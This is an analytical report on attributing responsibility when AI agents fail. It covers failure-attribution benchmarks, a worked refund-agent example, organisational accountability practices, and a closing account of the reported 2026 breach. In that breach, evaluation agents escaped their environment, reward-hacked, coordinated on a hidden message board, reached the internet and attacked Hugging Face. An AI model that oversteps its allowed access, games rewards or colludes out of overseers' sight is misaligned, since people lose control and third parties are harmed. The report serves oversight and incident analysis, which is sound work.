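| TraceElephant | Natural | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| AgentRx | Natural | 67–83% in three of the four groups | 36–83%, depending on the group |
| AgentErrata, the test set for AgentScope | Inserted | Not measured | 35.0% |
| Who&When Pro | Inserted | 85.1% (RecordRoute) | 90.9% (RecordRoute) |

For natural failures, the best methods therefore name the right agent in about two thirds to four fifths of cases. They name the right step in a third to three fifths of cases, or more if the run is very short. This is accurate enough to tell an engineer where to look first, but much too unreliable to decide who pays. An engineer who checked RecordRoute's top three suggestions, for example, would have found the labelled step in 78% of 126 failures from Who&When.

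The agent-level scores also make the methods look more accurate than they are. Bi and colleagues stopped using these scores because in many systems a few agents make most of the mistakes, so a program can score well by always naming the busiest agent.

### Ruling out the grader and the environment

All these methods start from a verdict that the run failed, and the verdict can be wrong. Jarmak distinguishes two ways a checking program can go wrong. It may not have run properly on the right version of the work, or it may have run as intended but with criteria that cannot separate acceptable from unacceptable work. In either case, an investigator who trusts the verdict will search the agent's record for a mistake, and a long record nearly always contains something that looks like one.

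In *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (September 2026), Raj, Lee and colleagues tested whether AI investigators can tell these cases apart. Their scheme assigns each root cause to the model, the harness, the environment or the grader. They collected 50 failed runs, with a median record length of 286,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and people labelled the cause of each failure. In their method, Continual Search, a model gives a diagnosis and is then told, over three more rounds, to challenge it and read evidence it has not yet opened.

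The instruction to search raised Claude Opus 4.8's F1 score, which combines the share of findings that are correct with the share of true causes they cover, from 0.471 to 0.608. Asking the model to reconsider raised it only to 0.479. GPT-5.5 scored 0.569 with both prompts, so the instruction to search helped it no more than asking it to reconsider.

The method also lowered scores on short records. GPT-5.5's score fell from 0.516 to 0.437 on Who&When, where the model had usually read the whole record before its first answer. Raj and colleagues think repeated challenges then push it to change a correct answer.

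In its first diagnosis, Claude Opus 4.8 identified only 5% of the failures caused by a defective benchmark and attributed the rest to something else. After a second round, it identified half, without wrongly attributing any other failure to the benchmark. A specialised auditing program found 83% of the defects, but about half of the defects it reported were not real. The sample was only fifty runs, but the first-round figure is a strong reason not to blame an agent after a single diagnosis.

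Faults in the environment are also easy to mistake for faults in the agent. In one of the cloud-service incidents that Barke and colleagues studied, a database query failed because the service receiving it was faulty. AgentRx had generated many checks on how the agent called the service but few on the service itself, so its evidence pointed towards the agent.

The environment can also contain the results of earlier work. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) cite ChainSWE, a benchmark in which coding agents fix a series of bugs. Agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when they started each one from a clean copy of the code, but only 36.5% when they inherited the code as earlier repairs had left it.

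In the refund example, the agent clearly failed, since the shop's accounts show that it owed £200 and paid £8,000. It is harder to judge whether the environment contributed. Occasional late confirmations are normal, and the vendor should have designed for them. But if the payment company had promised a reply within a second and regularly took a minute, it would have to join the dispute as a third company.

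### Changing the step and running it again

Most attribution methods rely on reading the finished record and judging what would have happened if a step had been different. They never include the test that their own definition of a decisive error requires. Pakhomov and Nijkamp object that reading the record cannot show whether a step caused the failure or merely accompanied it. They want investigators to restore the system to the moment before the suspected error, change only that error, and let the agent continue.

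Restoring the moment exactly is difficult. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools fail at random, then continued from the saved copies with a fixed program in place of a language model. The continuation differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when the tool failure rate was 5%, and in 20 when it was 20%. Continuations from the same saved state always matched one another, so comparing them would not have revealed the problem. The saved states left out the position in the random number sequence that determined when tools failed. When the researchers restored that position too, all the differences disappeared.

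The same problem could mislead the vendor. Suppose its engineers restore the refund agent to the moment before the second payment, add an instruction to check the account first, and see no repeat payment. The new instruction may have worked, or the payment company may have replied in time this time. The engineers also need to rerun the agent without the new instruction and confirm that it still pays twice. If the model runs on another company's computers, they may be unable to repeat a run exactly, and would then have to run both versions many times and compare how often each one fails.

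Experiments of this kind have so far improved accuracy only a little. On TraceElephant, letting the investigator rerun the system raised step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3% and agent accuracy from 65.9% to 66.7%. These experiments may matter more in a dispute, because a party that rejects an expert's reading of a log can repeat the experiment.

### From components to parties

The "responsible agent" in these benchmarks is software with a role, such as browsing the web or checking an answer. Identifying that agent rarely identifies the company responsible. In the larger part of Who&When, every agent runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and one algorithm generated all their instructions, so even a perfect score there would not show whether the model developer or the agent builder was at fault. Raj and colleagues' categories come closer to identifying a company because they separate the model from the harness,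 and the two often have different owners.

*Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, May 2026) argues that responsibility can be calculated if the parties record, from the design stage onwards, which components influence which others, who maintains each one, and what each party could have known. The table below gives the paper's symbols, slightly simplified.

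| Symbol | Meaning | In the refund example |
|---|---|---|
| τ | The run, as a sequence of states and actions | The 40 payments and the steps around them |
| ω | A harm that results from the run | The overpayment of £7,800 |
| P | A table listing each party p with the components it developed, deployed or maintains | Vendor: payment tool. Shop: refund policy, alert mailbox |
| κ(p, ω, τ) | Party p's causal contribution: the probability of ω in the actual run, minus its probability if p's relevant decisions were removed or neutralised | 1 for the shop, 1 for the vendor |
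| C(p) | The harms that a reasonably informed party in p's position would have foreseen | Repeated payments, for both |
| ρ(p, ω) | Party p's share of responsibility, from 0 to 1 | 0.5 each, if nothing is left over for institutions |
| ρ(inst) | The remainder, borne by institutions that could have closed the gap and did not | 0 in this version |
| R[p, ω, d] | Party p's responsibility for ω on dimension d, from 0 to 1 | Someone has to fill this in |
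| w(d) | The weight of dimension d; the weights add up to 1 | Someone has to choose this |

A party's share ρ is proportional to its contribution κ if it could have foreseen the harm, and zero if it could not. All the shares, including the institutional remainder, add up to 1. The responsibility tensor R is a table of numbers indexed by party, harm and dimension. Hu and colleagues suggest eight dimensions, among them law, morality, regulation and professional practice. Multiplying a party's entry on each dimension by that dimension's weight and adding the results should give its share ρ again.

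The weights can decide which party has the larger share of responsibility. Suppose there are only two dimensions, professional practice and law. The entries for practice are 0.7 for the vendor and 0.3 for the shop, and the entries for law are 0.3 for the vendor and 0.7 for the shop. The vendor's share is 0.62 if practice has a weight of 0.8 and law 0.2, but 0.38 if the weights are swapped.

Hu and colleagues leave the choice of weights to "domain-specific governance" and want the parties to record them before deployment. They consider how to set the weights an open question. They also argue, fairly, that visible weights at least let people see and contest a disagreement about values. But a large vendor could write favourable weights into its standard contract, and a small shop would probably accept them without noticing. The proposal also defines ρ twice, through κ and through the weights,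 and the formulas don't guarantee that both definitions give the same value.

The contribution score, like any judgement about causes, depends on how one describes the harm. The ownerless mailbox contributed nothing if the harm is described as "the customer was overpaid", but everything if it is described as "the customer was overpaid by more than £800". The score also fails when either of two faults would have been enough to cause the harm. If a fault at the shop and a separate fault at the vendor would each have caused all 39 extra payments, removing only one would not have prevented any of them, so both companies score zero and all the responsibility falls on institutions.

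So far, Hu and colleagues have tested only whether a monitor can recognise runs that are heading for failure. In tests on websites, for example, 51% of the partial runs in which the agent had typed a badly matched search query went on to fail. The researchers took such queries as a sign that the developer of the search skill was responsible, for not specifying its limits. The percentage shows that these queries predict failure, but tracing them to the developer was the researchers' own judgement, and the agent's model may have been just as much at fault.

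### Dividing the refund loss

In the refund example, the effect of each missing safeguard is known. The cap, the repeat check and the timeout test would each have prevented the entire £7,800 loss, and an alert owner would have prevented £7,000 of it. These amounts total £30,400, 3.9 times the actual loss, so the loss can't be divided simply by charging each party for what it could have prevented.

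The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among contributors, avoids this double counting. It credits each safeguard with the extra loss that safeguard prevents when added to those already in place, averaged over every order in which the four could be added.

Four safeguards can come in 24 orders. The alert owner comes first in six of them and averts £7,000 each time. In the other 18, an earlier safeguard has already averted everything the alert owner would have. The alert owner's average is therefore 6 × £7,000 ÷ 24 = £1,750. The cap also comes first in six orders, averting £7,800 each time. In two more it comes second, straight after the alert owner, and averts the remaining £800. The cap's average is (6 × £7,800 + 2 × £800) ÷ 24 = £2,016.67. The same calculation applies to the repeat check and the timeout test.

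| Missing safeguard | Party | Loss averted by this alone | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap per customer | Shop | £7,800 | £2,016.67 |
| Repeat check | Vendor | £7,800 | £2,016.67 |
| Timeout test and repair | Vendor | £7,800 | £2,016.67 |
| Owner for the alert mailbox | Shop | £7,000 | £1,750.00 |
| Total | | £30,400 | £7,800 (rounded) |

Adding up the shares by party gives the shop 48.3% of the loss and the vendor 51.7%. One could also treat each company as a single contributor, in which case each bears 50%, because either could have prevented the whole loss on its own.

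That difference is small, but others are larger. The vendor might argue that the missing repeat check and the missing test were a single failure, the release of an unsafe payment tool. Counting three safeguards instead of four lowers the vendor's share to 35% and raises the shop's to 65%. The shop could reply by splitting the vendor's omissions into smaller ones. The arithmetic is correct however the omissions are counted, so it cannot be used to choose between ways of counting.

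The calculation also leaves out fault. If the customer's refund request is counted as a fifth cause alongside the four missing safeguards, the Shapley value assigns £1,600 of the loss to a customer who did nothing wrong. The customer should clearly be excluded because they had no duty to prevent the overpayment, but causal contribution doesn't measure duty.

Duties also matter between the shop and the vendor. Most people would judge the two companies differently if the vendor had advised the shop in writing to set a cap and the shop had refused, or if the vendor had promised a tool that was safe to retry, but the figures in the table would stay the same. An investigator settling fault therefore has to find out what each company, and each person within it, had agreed to do. Some philosophers go further and reject dividing responsibility into shares at all.

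## How do organisations divide responsibility among their people and teams?

After a failure, an outsider who wants an explanation has to decide whom in the organisation to ask. Bovens, who defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, describes four strategies for this. He was writing about public bodies, where many people handle a decision and those who made it have often left before its effects appear. Companies that build or run AI agents have much the same problem.

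### Four ways to hold an organisation's members to account

**Corporate accountability** treats the organisation as a single actor. The shop can demand £7,800 from the vendor without knowing which engineer wrote the payment tool, and courts often take this approach because they don't have to identify individuals. Its main defect is that an organisation can change only through the people in it, and if the vendor simply pays, the engineer may never learn that anything went wrong.

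Under **hierarchical accountability**, the leader answers to outsiders for everything the organisation does, then questions the managers below, who question their own staff. Outsiders always know whom to hold responsible, but the penalty may have little to do with what the leader did. Accepting responsibility can also be a formality, as political leaders who publicly "take responsibility" often suffer few consequences, and doing so tends to end the search for whoever made the mistake.

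Under **collective accountability**, a forum can hold any member to account for the whole organisation. This is quick because the forum only has to establish membership, but it is unfair in most organisations. In Bovens's example of fraud at Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, a director who ordered secret accounts, a finance head who condoned them and a statistician who merely processed data could all be held equally accountable. He thinks the strategy suits only special cases, such as small bodies that make decisions together.

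**Individual accountability** means judging each person by their own contribution, as a medical tribunal judges a doctor. Bovens considers it morally far more adequate than the hierarchical and collective strategies. It also takes a lot of work, because someone has to establish what each person did and knew. When many people each contributed a little, the inquiry may find no one who deserves more than a reprimand.

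*The Quest for Responsibility* (Bovens, 1998) argues that individual accountability is the most promising of four models of accountability, but only if individuals have the chance to behave responsibly. Organisations therefore have to give people clear jobs and the means to do them before anything fails.

### Industry, organisation and team

Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue*, collected practices for responsible AI from 205 academic works and 69 items by companies, governments and other practitioners. In software engineering, a pattern is a reusable solution to a common problem. The catalogue sorts its governance patterns by who would use them:

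- At the industry level, regulators and other policy-setters use patterns such as a regulatory sandbox, which is a small, time-limited trial of a product under relaxed rules.
- At the organisation level, board members, executives and middle managers use patterns such as a software bill of materials, a list of the components in a product.
- At the team level, the users are development teams, from product managers to testers and operators.

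The catalogue's only group at the team level is the development team, which leaves a gap for companies that buy their agents. The shop, for example, has no development team. The catalogue covers the person who should have read the shop's alerts only as one of the "employees", whom the organisation expects to follow responsible-AI principles in their work. Lu and colleagues searched the literature up to July 2022, before companies had much experience of running agents.

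Singapore's framework for agentic AI directly addresses organisations that deploy agents. CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos* describes the first version, from January 2026, as a best-practice guide. A revision in May drew on comments from more than 60 companies. IMDA, the regulator that wrote the framework, illustrates how an organisation could divide duties among four groups. Senior decision-makers set the permitted uses, the limits on data access and the procedure for escalating problems. Product teams write the detailed requirements, build and test the agent, and monitor it after release. Cybersecurity teams set minimum protections and attack the system to find weaknesses. Users attend training, follow the usage policy and report faults.

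This division works well for a company that builds its own agents. In the refund example, however, the product team works for the vendor, while the shop owns the money and the alert mailbox. If both companies copied the list without discussing it, each could reasonably think the other was monitoring the agent. IMDA advises deployers to settle such obligations in their contracts with suppliers.

Older proposals were often vaguer. In *Responsible AI Governance*, Batool, Zowghi and Bano (2024) reviewed 61 studies published between 2013 and 2023, and asked of each one who governs an AI system, what they govern, at which stage and by what means. Nineteen of the studies proposed solutions for organisations, and only four of those answered every question. One of the four assigns the work only to unnamed "multiple parties". The other three assign it to a data management group, a steering committee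 with sub-committees for each project, and public managers, respectively. Twenty of the 61 studies concentrated on the means and neglected other questions, such as who should act and when.

### A matrix for the refund agent

A responsibility matrix is a table that shows, for each task, who is responsible (does the work), accountable (answers for it), consulted and informed. Managers usually call it a RACI matrix, after the initials of those four roles. A tester can be responsible for a test while their manager is accountable for it. The usual rule is to name only one accountable person per task, because two people may each assume that the other is dealing with it.

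The accounting firm PwC uses a similar division in Singapore for a system of three agents that drafts sections of internal reports. According to IMDA, the owner of the use case is accountable for the system's responsible use and human oversight. A technology risk team advises on controls. PwC's AI Factory builds and monitors the system, and the specialists who use it check each draft before anyone relies on it.

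The shop and the vendor had no matrix. If they had drawn one on the day the agent went live, it might have looked like this:

| Task | Does the work | Answers for it | Consulted | Informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set limits on refunds | Shop's refunds manager | Shop's finance director | Vendor's product manager | Shop's customer service staff |
| Build the payment tool | Vendor's engineers | Vendor's product manager | Shop's refunds manager | Vendor's testers |
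| Test the agent before release | Vendor's testers | Vendor's product manager | Vendor's engineers | Shop's operations manager |
| Read alerts and stop the agent | **Nobody** | Shop's operations manager | Vendor's engineers | Shop's finance director |

The operations manager was accountable for the agent's operation as part of the job, but nobody was assigned to read the alerts (the empty cell in the last row). As a result, the loss grew from £800 to £7,800.

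The cap, repeat check and timeout test were missing even though each was someone's job, so their rows in the matrix have no empty cell. A matrix can reveal that nobody has a task, but not that the person assigned to it will do it badly. It also can't reveal a task that was left off the list. If the two companies had forgotten to include alerts, every cell would have had a name and the matrix would have looked complete. It is safer to list what could go wrong first, then turn each item into a task, and only then add the names.

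What people do may also differ from the matrix. Herrmann (2026), in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI*, argues that management's rules take effect only as far as they enter everyday practice, which depends more on conventions that a group develops over time. Suppose the shop's matrix named a supervisor as the reader of alerts, but a colleague in customer service had always read them instead. Alerts would then go unread when that colleague was on holiday.

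### A named owner for each agent

Large companies may not even know which agents they have. For *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, Elsayed and Jones (2026) interviewed ten governance practitioners and experts at companies that were expanding their use of agents. Some companies had thousands of agents, many made by employees without technical training. Almost all the interviewees agreed that the first step is an inventory showing which agents exist, who owns them, where they run and whether they are active. They also feared that agents would keep giving themselves tasks with no clear human owner to stop them.

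The same study surveyed 370 executives who take part in decisions on AI governance. Of these, 80.2% rated automated safeguards that block an agent when it breaks a policy as critical or highly critical, and 76.1% gave audit trails one of those ratings. Forty percent rated human oversight of high-impact decisions as highly critical, but this figure isn't comparable with the other two because it excludes those who chose "critical". Elsayed and Jones work for Credo AI, which sells AI governance software and would benefit if companies wanted more of it. The survey measured what executives consider important and does not report how many of their companies had named an owner for each agent.

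IMDA recommends giving every agent its own verifiable identity, tied to a person, a department or a supervising agent, and keeping all identities in one central register. A person is the safest choice. In a department, everyone may assume that someone else is checking the agent. A supervising agent needs an owner too, so the register must eventually lead back to a person.

An organisation can also record ownership for each action. *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (2026) describes a system that stores who requested an action, who owns the policy that permitted it, who owns the running system, who has final authority and who approved the action, if anyone did. For the refund agent's first payment, the field for the owner of the running system might well have been blank. A program can check for a blank field and refuse to pay, which is more reliable than depending on someone to notice a gap in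 a spreadsheet.

### Approval gates

An approval gate is a point where an agent must wait for a person's consent. IMDA suggests gates for high-stakes actions, irreversible actions such as payments, unusual behaviour, and anything else the user wants to be asked about.

Dayos, a software company whose agent handles internal IT requests, decides where to require human approval by asking how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent proposes a repair and an engineer must approve it. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

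Approval gates are easy to put in the wrong place. Suppose the shop had required approval for any refund above £500. All 40 payments were for £200, so none would have needed approval. A £500 gate on the total paid to one customer would have stopped the agent at the third payment, which would have brought the total to £600, and the shop would have lost £200.

An approval gate also achieves little if the approver cannot judge the request. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) argues that to authorise an action, the approver has to see what is uncertain about it and have a real opportunity to change, limit or refuse it. Otherwise the organisation has a record of who approved the action but does not know why. Tencent, the Chinese technology company, tries to help approvers by having its coding agent explain complicated commands in plain language, including their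 side effects. It also keeps some approvals in force so that its engineers do not have to answer the same request repeatedly.

People who approve hundreds of requests tend to stop reading them. IMDA therefore recommends tracking how often approvers reject or change an action and how long they take. A low rejection rate may mean that approvers accept everything without reading it, or that the agent is usually right. The shop would have to recheck a sample of approved refunds to tell the difference.

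*A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) proposes removing approval gates gradually as an agent proves reliable. In its example, a written policy requires an agent that answers customers' emails to get approval after drafting each one, from the person who started the task and through a specified channel. This is clear and practical, although that person may be in a hurry to finish the task.

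### Limits on authority

Limits restrict what an agent can do even when no one is monitoring it. IMDA recommends giving an agent only the tools and data it needs, and enforcing this in the software that controls access, because written instructions to the model are less reliable. A cap in the payment system would have applied however the refund agent interpreted its instructions.

IMDA also advises that people should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. This rule leaves a loophole, which a healthcare professional described to Elsayed and Jones. An employee with access to patients' records creates an agent that has the same access, then shares it with a colleague who is not allowed to see those records. The colleague can then get them by asking the agent. To close the loophole, the company has to check the permissions of whoever is using the agent as well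 as its creator's. It also has to decide who is responsible for a shared agent, because the creator may not know what colleagues are doing with it.

Companies can set limits by the type of agent. The drug company MSD, which has 75,000 employees, sorts agents into five levels of agency. Agents at the lower levels get a light review. Those at the highest levels have to wait until the company has software that enforces its policies while agents run. By default, MSD also confines agents that come with other companies' products to those products, because nobody may have tested how they behave elsewhere.

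### Incident roles

Teams that run online services usually decide in advance who receives an alert, who leads the response, who may shut a system down and who informs customers. Agents need the same arrangements, but somebody must also decide how much freedom the agent keeps while people investigate. *Software Engineering in the Agent Era* describes a sequence in which an agent first needs approval to act, then may not change anything, and finally stops. An employee who hesitates to shut down all refunds on a busy evening might readily require the agent to get approval for them instead.

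Such a sequence requires finer controls than some business platforms in Staufer and colleagues' index provide. IMDA gives repeated failed tool calls as an example of an event that should trigger an alert, which is close to what happened to the refund agent. It also recommends that agents refuse to act when the person who should approve an action cannot be reached. Under that rule, some refunds are delayed when a supervisor is absent, but without it the harm to the shop may be much greater.

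### Can one person own thousands of fast actions?

One objection to naming owners is that a person cannot watch an agent that acts faster than they can read, let alone thousands of agents. IMDA accepts that continuous human oversight of all agent workflows becomes impractical at scale, and practitioners told Elsayed and Jones that deployers struggle to oversee every agent and its decisions.

The objection rules out only the kind of ownership in which the owner approves or reviews everything. An owner can instead answer for the limits on what the agent may do, the alerts that show when something is wrong, and the response to those alerts. A person can make these decisions at a normal pace. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* similarly argues that people should answer in proportion to their influence and control, and that asking an executive to reconstruct every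 operation of a model would not be feasible and might not be informative.

This reply works only if the owner's arrangements are as fast as the agent. Suppose the refund agent had tried again every 30 seconds, making all 40 payments in about 20 minutes. If an owner had read the alert and stopped the agent ten minutes after the fifth payment, another 20 payments would have gone out and the loss would have been £4,800. If the alert had paused the agent automatically, the loss would have been £800, even with nobody awake. An owner of a fast agent should therefore spend more time setting automatic limits than monitoring the agent.

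The number of agents still matters, because someone has to set sensible limits for each one and revise them when the agent's work changes. A manager named as responsible for a thousand agents probably does this for very few of them. When one fails, everyone may blame that manager, even if they could have done little to prevent it.

### Who accepts the risk that remains?

*Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (September 2026) proposes that an organisation should establish who has the authority to accept the risk that remains after all the tests and limits. It calls this person or formal role a "responsibility anchor". *AgenticOS* (June 2026) had already used the phrase when discussing high-risk actions, which it says need a clearly identifiable person to authorise them. The September paper applies the idea to every change in an organisation's software.

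An anchor is a person who has the final decision, either on everything or in one area. A responsibility matrix may not identify the anchors, because it can name accountable people without showing whether one can overrule another. A single-centre organisation has one anchor, who decides everything. A multi-anchor organisation has at least two, each with the final decision in their own area, and neither can overrule the other under the normal rules. The number of workers or agents doesn't affect which type an organisation is. A founder who goes from one coding agent to twenty is still the only anchor. Two engineers form a multi-anchor organisation if each holds an independent veto.

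The paper's example is a system that records online orders. It lists two kinds of order as "cancelled": those that the customer cancelled and those that closed automatically because the payment took too long. The company wants a separate "expired" status for the second kind. An agent can write the code quickly, but the change affects both orders and payments, and each area has its own anchor. The rule for accepting a change x is

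Accepted(x) = Eligible(x) AND Accept(orders, x) AND Accept(payments, x)

where "eligible" means that the change has passed six checks, covering matters such as clear requirements, sufficient evidence and readiness for operation. If the payments anchor has not yet decided, the change waits. If nobody has valid authority over payments, the change fails one of the six checks and cannot go forward for acceptance at all.

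To identify the anchors, the paper recommends comparing the written rules, the technical permissions and what people actually do. Someone who can merge code into a product may not have the authority to accept the business risk of releasing it. The organisation has to settle any conflict between the three kinds of evidence before it accepts the change.

In the refund example, nobody formally accepted the risk of running the agent. Under this proposal, the agent could not have gone live until the operations manager had accepted that risk in writing, and a manager who has to do that is quite likely to ask who will read the alerts. This is an advantage over a matrix, where an empty cell does not prevent the agent from going live.

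However, each additional anchor can delay a change. The paper's model also omits emergency overrides and alternative approvers, both of which a real company would need as soon as an anchor fell ill. Finally, the scheme assumes that all the anchors follow the same rules, but a shop and its vendor do so only if their contract provides for it.

### Do these methods reduce failures?

None of these proposals includes data on failures before and after an organisation adopted it. *Software Engineering in the Agent Era* offers a theory and leaves testing it empirically to later studies. Cheng and colleagues state that their email agent is an illustration, not an empirical evaluation. Batool and colleagues found many governance solutions in the earlier literature but say that significant questions remain about how well they work in practice.

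IMDA's case studies show that companies can put such arrangements into practice, but they only describe what the companies set up. Dayos reports that it retired its old ticketing system in 45 days and saves $121,000 a year in licence fees. It gives no error rate for any of its three groups of requests, so readers can't tell whether the engineers' approvals prevent mistakes or only slow the work down.

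The case for these methods therefore rests mainly on reasoning. It is strongest for automatic limits, because a working cap prevents an overpayment whatever people do, and for assigning someone to read alerts, because nobody can act on an unread alert. It is weaker for approvals, which depend on tired people paying attention, and for matrices, which depend on everyone following them.

A company with thousands of agents could test some of this fairly cheaply by choosing half of them at random, giving each an owner with the power to stop it, and comparing the two halves after six months. It would need to compare the money lost and how long each failure lasted. Counting reported failures could make the agents with owners look worse, because owners who read their alerts will report failures that would otherwise have gone unnoticed.

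## How was responsibility spread within OpenAI before the Hugging Face breach?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability left their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had trained the models, built the harness and run the test, so it was the model developer, agent builder and deployer. Unlike the shop in the refund example, OpenAI had people reading its alerts. Staff noticed signs of trouble three times in the seven weeks before the breach, and each time the work continued or soon resumed.

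### What staff knew, and when

The fullest public account is the technical report that OpenAI published on August 26. OpenAI does not say in it who had the authority to stop a run, so the third column below is inferred from who was running or reviewing the work. The "message board" was a shared internal service where agents left each other notes, although they were supposed to work in isolation.

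| Date | What people at OpenAI knew | Who could have stopped the work | Missing from OpenAI's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team had seen an agent use the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Whoever ran the training | Which team it was and whom it told |
| June 27 | On-call responders had traced a security alert to the evaluation and its message board | The responders, or whoever took their advice | Why they advised that the test need not stop |
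| July 5–7 | Responders had found that agents controlled the shared service, but their leaders were unaware of the message board | Whoever approved the restart on July 7 | Who that was, and on what conditions |
| July 11–13 | Apparently nothing about the breach | Evaluation and security staff, had they known | Whether anyone was reviewing the runs |
| July 19–20 | Responders had a new alert, then evidence linking it to Hugging Face | Security responders, who did stop it | Whether they needed anyone's approval |

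At the time of the May observation, OpenAI was still training the research model that later drove most of the breach, while agents had access to the message board and, unintentionally, the internet. If someone had halted the training and closed both routes, the model itself might have turned out differently.

The June 27 advice is fairly easy to understand. The evaluation, ExploitGym, asks a model to find and exploit weaknesses in software, so an engineer who sees hacking during the test may well think the test is working. But agents had taken control of the shared service the day before, and responders did not discover this until July 5, after heavy agent activity caused an outage.

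The response to the outage was quick by ordinary standards. Responders opened a security incident, took the service offline the same day and told its supplier about the flaw on July 6. But according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know that the message board existed or understand why the agents' messages mattered. The team that saw the board in May may have worked in a distant part of the company. The on-call responders who found it in June were presumably much closer to those leaders, which makes the second lapse harder to excuse. Testing resumed on July 7, and agents were back on the internet just after midnight.

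Hugging Face discovered the breach before OpenAI did and announced it on July 16. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. On July 19, an alert about agents' activity inside OpenAI's own systems led responders to investigate, and they began stopping the runs about five and a half hours later. Staff could evidently halt an evaluation within hours once somebody decided to. The responders connected the activity to Hugging Face on July 20, nine days after the breach began.

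Outside researchers have questioned how complete this timeline is. According to The News International's *OpenAI autonomous agents probed Hugging Face for vulnerabilities weeks before major breach* (2026), independent investigations found that OpenAI's agents had been examining Hugging Face's systems well before July. In its report, OpenAI records some activity on Hugging Face in May, but attributes it to unrelated research and finds no evidence linking it to the breach.

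### Where the causes arose

Some of the causes date from training. In its review after the breach, OpenAI found that it had sometimes rewarded reward hacking, in which a model succeeds by a method that its developers did not intend. For example, an agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original obtained the original, copied it and received the reward. Reward hacking and serious cases of agents sharing data without permission both became more common during one of the research model's training runs. OpenAI had also trained the model to be persistent and to collaborate. The company has studied reward hacking for about a decade, so its researchers could have foreseen the general problem, though perhaps not the form it took.

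The design of the test environment gave agents from separate runs access to the same service, many with the same credentials. OpenAI also left out many of the safeguards its customers get, because it wanted to measure the models' full ability. That aim is reasonable, but it does not explain the lack of monitoring, because a program that only reads a model's written reasoning and alerts staff would not have lowered the model's score. OpenAI already had such monitors, and says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it used them on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on these evaluations.

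The missing safeguards seem to have mattered a lot. When OpenAI later tested models on ExploitGym with ChatGPT's harness and instructions, their tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases.

Evaluation staff gave agents tasks that may have had no solution. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by an OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The benchmark's creators had said that some tasks might be impossible. OpenAI also let some agents work far longer than its customers' agents can, and found that agents were more likely to join the board the longer they worked. Evaluation staff could have removed the unsolved tasks or stopped agents sooner, but either change would have made the test a poorer measure of what the models could do.

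The main weakness in incident response was escalation. OpenAI's technical report of August 26 says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while its blog post of the same day says "should have". The report's wording means only that an earlier response was possible, while the blog post's comes close to an admission of fault. The blog post's timeline also leaves out the June 27 alert, the clearest case of staff considering whether to stop and deciding against it.

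### Who may stop a run now

OpenAI is adding a procedure for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour the developer did not intend, to its existing incident response plan. The procedure will define which behaviours staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who decides whether to pause work, isolate systems, notify other companies and approve a restart. Since OpenAI needs to clarify these decisions after the breach, it probably had not settled them beforehand. This may be why nobody outside the company can tell who approved the restart of July 7.

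The most concrete change is that OpenAI now expects responders to a severe alert to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It is also working on software that would end an evaluation if nobody answers the alert. Responders now need a good reason to let a test continue. In June, they let one continue because they saw no need to stop it.

Even so, the rule might not have stopped the test on June 27. That alert was genuine, and the responders correctly identified the evaluation as its source but misjudged how serious it was. Whether the rule would have stopped the test depended on the severity levels, which OpenAI was still developing in August.

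OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This may be somewhat optimistic, because the company used lessons from the incident to improve its monitors for the review. But the on-call staff already had an alert two weeks before the breach, so earlier detection would have helped only if somebody had then stopped the work.

Two bodies oversee these remedies. The Safety Advisory Group consists of OpenAI's safety leaders and makes recommendations to management. The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In its report, OpenAI does not say whether either body heard about the warnings before the breach, so it is unclear whether either failed to act on them.

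The company also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training, on its latest models intended for release, and moved staff to security, safety and alignment. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. Neither August publication names the people who made the decisions of June 27 and July 7, or mentions consequences for any individual.

### What outside investigators could examine

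OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' behaviour. They came from METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), they worked at OpenAI's offices for six days and received about 1,300 records of agents' runs and 1.2 million entries from the message board. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its model for the analysis, worth about $400,000.

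OpenAI set the dates, from June 26 to July 13. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, how the agents reasoned and whether they concealed their actions. Six resembled questions the investigators had proposed in an earlier post, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the benchmark contributed. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned remedies. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general terms of the agreement. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from redactions they point out.

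These limits restrict what is known about the staff's actions more than what is known about the agents'. The investigators could establish that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the breach, to read the records. They acknowledge that it made errors and that they could not rule out deception. But they had no mandate to ask why on-call staff let the test continue or who restarted it. The seven questions did not cover the decisions of June 27 and July 7, although both fell within the agreed dates. The warning in May was outside both the questions and the dates.

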